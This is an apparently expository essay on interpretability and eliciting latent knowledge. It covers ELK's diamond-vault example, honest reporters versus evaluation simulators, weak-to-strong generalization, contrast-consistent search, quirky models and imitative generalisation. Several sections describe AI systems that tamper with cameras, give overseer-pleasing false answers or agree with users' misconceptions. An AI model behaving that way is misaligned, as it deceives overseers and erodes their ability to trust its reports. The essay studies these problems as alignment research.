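Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions with serious consequences, people should replace opaque models with ones that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether such decisions ever require an opaque model. Concept bottleneck models are one way to follow this advice for images, but the results on birds show that developers still have to check what each concept score depends on.

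They may also have to accept lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that lists of concepts are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that will matter. For instance, a model with no concept for scales will struggle to identify reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends some leakage, and argues that users can still correct such a model if it is also trained to predict the right label when every concept has its correct value.

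The drawback is that the user no longer gets the full reasons for an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong. If the answer depends only on the listed concepts, they do explain it, even though the model will be wrong more often.

Accuracy suffers less if the explanation doesn't have to use labelled concepts. The model in *Keeping Parts Honest* identified 92.0% of a sample from the same bird collection, and the contributions it assigns to parts such as the wing add up almost exactly to its score. But the user learns only how much the wing contributed, not what about the wing mattered.

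### Learning the model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for the concepts that machines use. They worry that familiar names hide how these concepts differ from human ones. For example, researchers called a unit in a language model a "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would have reminded them that the unit probably differs from the human concept in ways they haven't yet discovered.

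One objection is that people can describe any machine concept in existing words if they use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. Another objection is that machines' concepts will come to match people's as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues instead expect the gap between the two sets of concepts to widen once machines can do things that people can't.

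There is some evidence that people can learn such concepts. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, is much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its representations for directions that accounted for its plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and if another AI system could learn and use it. They then turned the concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

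In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in positions like this, all four grandmasters chose its moves more often than before.

Four grandmasters is a very small sample, and choosing the same moves as AlphaZero doesn't prove that they had the same concept. They learned from examples, so the study also doesn't show that anyone could put the concepts into words. The closest result for image classifiers is the experiment in which ophthalmologists learned to tell men's retinas from women's, but the ophthalmologists learned only part of what networks can detect.

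Teaching people this way takes time and often expertise, and some features may be too faint for anyone to learn to see. A chess champion can learn a new idea by working through puzzles, but a patient who asks why a model flagged a scan would usually have to rely on a doctor who had learned the concept.

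## Cases the labellers would get wrong

Human answers are a usable standard for judging a model on distorted pictures that people can still name. They were not a usable standard for the moles in Hekler and colleagues' study, because only biopsy results could distinguish a model that detects melanoma from one that predicts dermatologists' diagnoses. For many questions that people would like a capable model to answer, there is no test comparable to a biopsy.

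### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to illustrate the problem. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of.

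People can judge the video but often can't follow the actions that lead to it. A sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera could produce the same reassuring video as one that stops the thief. To predict that video correctly, the predictor's computation must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

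The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would get a perfect score. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude. It is a kind of evaluation simulator, a term that also covers simulators of non-human evaluators.

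Both reporters are right whenever the person would be right, so they have the same training loss. But when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". More training questions of the same kind can't separate them, however carefully people check the answers. Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss than the translator.

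Extra cameras would let people answer more questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to rely on it, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool the extra cameras too.

### The code reviewer

Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalise the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In one example, a model learns to classify code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Some code contains faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Suppose the training set contains no such code and the engineer labels everything in it correctly.

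| | Sound code | Code with an obvious fault | Code with a subtle fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer's verdict | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Honest model | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Evaluation simulator | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Neither a thousand more training examples nor a test set from the first two columns would distinguish the honest model from the simulator.

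Friedl and colleagues call a model honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world. An honest answer can be false, like that of a football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call and repeats it. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable settings, a sufficiently capable model with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty in those settings, if people could always recognise the truth.

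Friedl and colleagues first prove that when labellers make mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model is a dishonest evaluation simulator. Suppose the engineer approves 80% of the programs with a certain fault in how they handle leap years. To get the highest possible score, a model has to answer "correct" for these programs, even if its own computation has registered the fault. If the engineer instead missed only 20% of the faults, at random, the honest answer would still score best, much as random labelling errors do less harm than shared ones.

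The proof of this result covers only the training distribution, where a model that treated leap years as an exception and was honest about everything else would score just as well. One predictable mistake therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will simulate the engineer on new kinds of code.

The second result assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, as in the table. If training doesn't favour any one of several equally capable models, it may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the engineer's answer. Both lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so a model that gives the engineer's answer can be perfect in training and still be wrong about subtle faults. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

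### Is training really indifferent?

Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two models if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. In practice, training favours some models over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. If honesty is the simplest way to fit the labels, training might produce an honest model without help from the evaluator.

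Whether answering honestly is simpler than simulating a person's answer depends on how the predictor represents the world. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag, while the predictor might store what is at every point in space. Translating between the two takes only a search through the points, which seems simpler than reproducing a person's reasoning. If the predictor's description of the world is very unlike a person's, however, translating could be more complicated than simulating.

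Researchers could also try to build in a preference for honesty. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the problem, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simple human simulator would do badly, because its answers depend only on what a person would see. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers. It would work out which situations are consistent with the video, pick one at random and answer as if that one were real. Its answers would vary widely without being any more honest. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this reporter is also simpler than one that translates.

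Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables. In the code example, both would have a variable for whether the code is correct. The evidence on representations gives reason to doubt this, since SigLIP's distances matched people's broad groups only after a transformation learned from human judgements, and some units in image networks have no good name. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without shared variables it is unclear what an honest answer would be. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

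Dropping the assumption could make simulation harder, because the assumption gives the model a variable for the engineer's verdict. Without a convenient representation of its evaluator's mistakes, a network may have trouble copying them. Dropping the assumption doesn't make honest training any easier, though, because the model would then have to both translate and report.

### Strong models with weak teachers

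It is difficult to test any of this directly, because nobody can score answers that people can't check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a weak model. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the large model with another copy that had trained on correct labels. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered is

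(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher),

which is 0 if the student is only as good as its teacher and 1 if the bad labels did no harm.

On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

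They also ran a small test on ImageNet. AlexNet, a network from 2012, labelled 40,000 validation pictures. The students were DINO networks, which had already learned from unlabelled pictures. They trained only a simple final layer on AlexNet's labels.

| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
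| DINO, vision transformer | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

"Correct" here means matching ImageNet's labels, which contain many mistakes. Even so, both students classified pictures better than the network that taught them. The transformer gained more in total but fell further short of what it could have achieved.

This seems to contradict the cross-entropy argument, under which the best prediction of AlexNet's labels includes AlexNet's mistakes. Burns and colleagues agree that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover nothing. Their students had limited data and trained only briefly. When the gap in size between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment instead of at the end of training would have raised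 the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

In many cases, the students agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so they did copy some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for larger models to fit.

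They then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In follow-up experiments by EleutherAI, a research group, only a version of this term showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

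Later theory supports the idea that the student does well partly because it doesn't fully learn the teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* says earlier explanations rely on three differences between student and teacher: the student has more capacity, is more strongly constrained during training, or stops training before it learns all the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that the student shouldn't be trained too much, and adds that the teacher must be fairly accurate and well calibrated. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical setting, training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer.

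Human labellers may be worse teachers than small models in one respect. A model trained on a great deal of human writing probably represents human misconceptions well, so it could copy them easily. Burns and colleagues raise this difference. In their experiment with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. They also point out that their language models' training data already included examples of people performing well on many of these tasks, which would not be true of tasks beyond human ability. The ImageNet test avoids that second problem because the DINO networks had never trained on labels.

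Another option is to use only labels that people are sure of. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess, training models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse, even though the labels contained no mistakes to copy.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

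If a model's computation contains the right answer, researchers might be able to find it there without relying on what the model outputs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It adds "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to another, and records a language model's representation of each. It then looks for a direction in the representation space that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, with the lowest average value of

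[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Answering 0.5 to everything is consistent but gives a loss of 0.25.

Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one response, were right 67.2% of the time, and a simple classifier trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on its representations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, because the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models.

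A direction that tracks the engineer's verdicts would also satisfy the formula. The engineer never judges the same program both correct and incorrect, so this direction would be just as consistent and confident as one that tracks the truth. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy. Fabien Roger found in 2023 that this step alone could make some random directions look accurate, and Scott Emmons argued that the method's performance comes from the paired questions.

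Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed a test in which a model's output would sometimes differ from the right answer. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". When checking addition, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. In the inference task, it relies on words such as "not", the same cue that labellers had accidentally left in real datasets. The researchers made 96 of these models, from eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

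They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use one layer's representation, to predict the right answers in Alice's contexts. This training has the same ambiguity as the code reviewer's. In Alice's contexts, the right answer is also what the model will output, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's questions, probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer instead.

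The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between Bob's answers and the truth. When it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% under the same conditions. A simpler method based on the same paired questions also recovered 54%, which fits Emmons's argument. Training on every question, including the hard ones, reduced contrast-consistent search to 15%, although methods that need no labels should in theory benefit from it.

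Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged any departure from it. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. They did worse on the few question sets where the two characters' answers hardly differed, which suggests they mostly detected the change in behaviour and not just the name.

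These results show that a model can output a wrong answer while the right one remains accessible, but not that the right answer will be as accessible in a model that has learned to predict people. Mallen and colleagues trained their models on correct labels for Alice, so representing the truth separately from Bob's rule helped the models fit the training data. Someone training a model on questions that nobody can answer would not have those correct labels.

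### Predicting approval

Chatbots usually learn partly from a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Further training then adjusts the chatbot to give answers with high predicted approval. The reward model therefore also predicts human labels, and the most accurate one possible would predict a preference for the wrong answer wherever people have one.

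Optimisation can make rare mistakes common. Suppose a chatbot could give 1,000 different answers to a hard question. One is wrong but so convincing that 95% of people would approve of it, while the right answers are difficult to follow and get 80%. Choosing at random would produce the wrong answer only once in 1,000 times, but choosing the answer with the highest approval predicted by a reward model produces it every time. This happens even though the reward model makes no errors about what people would approve of. The plan that tampers with the vault's camera is selected for the same reason.

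The studies here provide only indirect evidence that this happens. Mallen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI assistants tend to agree with users' misconceptions, probably because their training relies too much on human feedback. Agreeing with a user's existing mistake is different from persuading them of a new one. Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments measured the accuracy of reward models, but did not use them to train a chatbot. And their low figure of about 10% measures how well a student predicts human preferences, not how well it recognises true answers.

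Harris and colleagues tested evaluation-conditioned training, a way to train a model with a flawed reward. Each training example comes with a description of how the evaluator judges answers. At deployment, the model receives a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. The aim is for the model to associate the flaws with the evaluator that has them, so that they stop affecting its answers when the description changes.

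In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. In the final test, the evaluator was described as not suggestible at all.

| Training | Wrong agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
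| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The flawed reward did not make the model noticeably more agreeable, since it already agreed with wrong answers very often. If the rewards for agreement were spread evenly over their range, they averaged 1, the same as the reward for disagreeing, so without descriptions the reward did little to change the model's behaviour. Correct descriptions more than halved how often the model agreed with wrong answers, but the result varied greatly between runs, and three of the nine did not overcome its original tendency to agree.

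The other experiment used politically slanted articles as training data. A second AI model judged the trained models' answers even-handed 64.8% of the time with correct descriptions and 49.8% without them. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method prevented only part of the drop.

Harris and colleagues could easily describe the flaws in the feedback accurately because they had put them there themselves. If nobody has noticed that the engineer misses certain faults, the employer can't describe them. The method also still relies on the evaluation simulator, now used to simulate a better evaluator. Its success depends on whether the model represents a perfect evaluator correctly in cases where real evaluators fail.

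### Letting people judge the rules

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a proposal by Paul Christiano in which people judge the rules that lead to a model's answers to hard questions, instead of checking the answers.

Her example is a classifier of dog breeds. The labellers know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds. They have one set of photographs with correct labels, in which every husky is on snow, and a second set without labels, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network could learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule works perfectly on the first set but fails on the second. A person would find it very strange, even without knowing what a husky looks like.

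The procedure searches for a set of written instructions, z, with the highest value of

ln P(z) + Σ ln P(y | x, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following them would assign to the correct label y for picture x. The sum is over the labelled photographs. Asking people about every possible z would take far too long, so models learn to predict both kinds of judgement.

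Suppose that "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" has a log plausibility of −10, and the rule about white pixels has −30. If people using either rule give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 photographs, the log probabilities of the labels sum to about −10.5 for both rules, so the labels alone can't separate them. Adding the log plausibilities gives totals of −20.5 and −40.5, so the sensible rule scores higher.

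People then use the winning instructions to label some photographs from the second set, and a final model learns to predict those labels. It trains on the same kind of pictures it will have to classify, including huskies on grass, so it never has to extend a rule from snow to grass by itself. The final model still predicts what people would say, but these people have instructions that draw on all the labelled data. Barnes describes the goal as answers like those a person would give after learning from all the data the model has seen.

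A large amount of data can outweigh even a strong human preference. If the white-pixel rule gave each correct label a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.90 over 10,000 photographs, its sum would be about 110 higher, which would more than offset the difference of 20 in plausibility. This is desirable when the data show something surprising but true, but harmful when they contain a shortcut.

In a comment on the proposal, Richard Ngo objected that people are bad at judging how plausible even fairly simple statements are, which is why they need science. Barnes replied that there is no better starting point than the best judgement of people with AI assistance, who could choose to adopt the network's preferences if they thought those were better. Ngo also asked how this differs from training a model to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for suspicious explanations. She answered that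 such explanations need not match the reasoning behind the predictions. In imitative generalisation, people must use the instructions to make the predictions, so instructions that sound good but don't work get a low score.

The main difficulty is writing the instructions. Recognising a husky may depend on visual patterns that people can't put into words, and Barnes thinks it is much less clear how to help people follow instructions about a subject like protein folding. She suggests z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this unit detects dog ears". People would run the network and use the notes to judge whether its structure makes sense.

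But the notes might be wrong. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky detector", the network would do just as well on the first set of photographs. People could notice the error if they saw that ears, tails and fur had no effect on the detector. They would have much more trouble with a unit that responds to a real feature of huskies that has no name. Barnes calls the idea a research proposal rather than an algorithm, because it is unclear whether any set of notes could let people use everything a network has learned.
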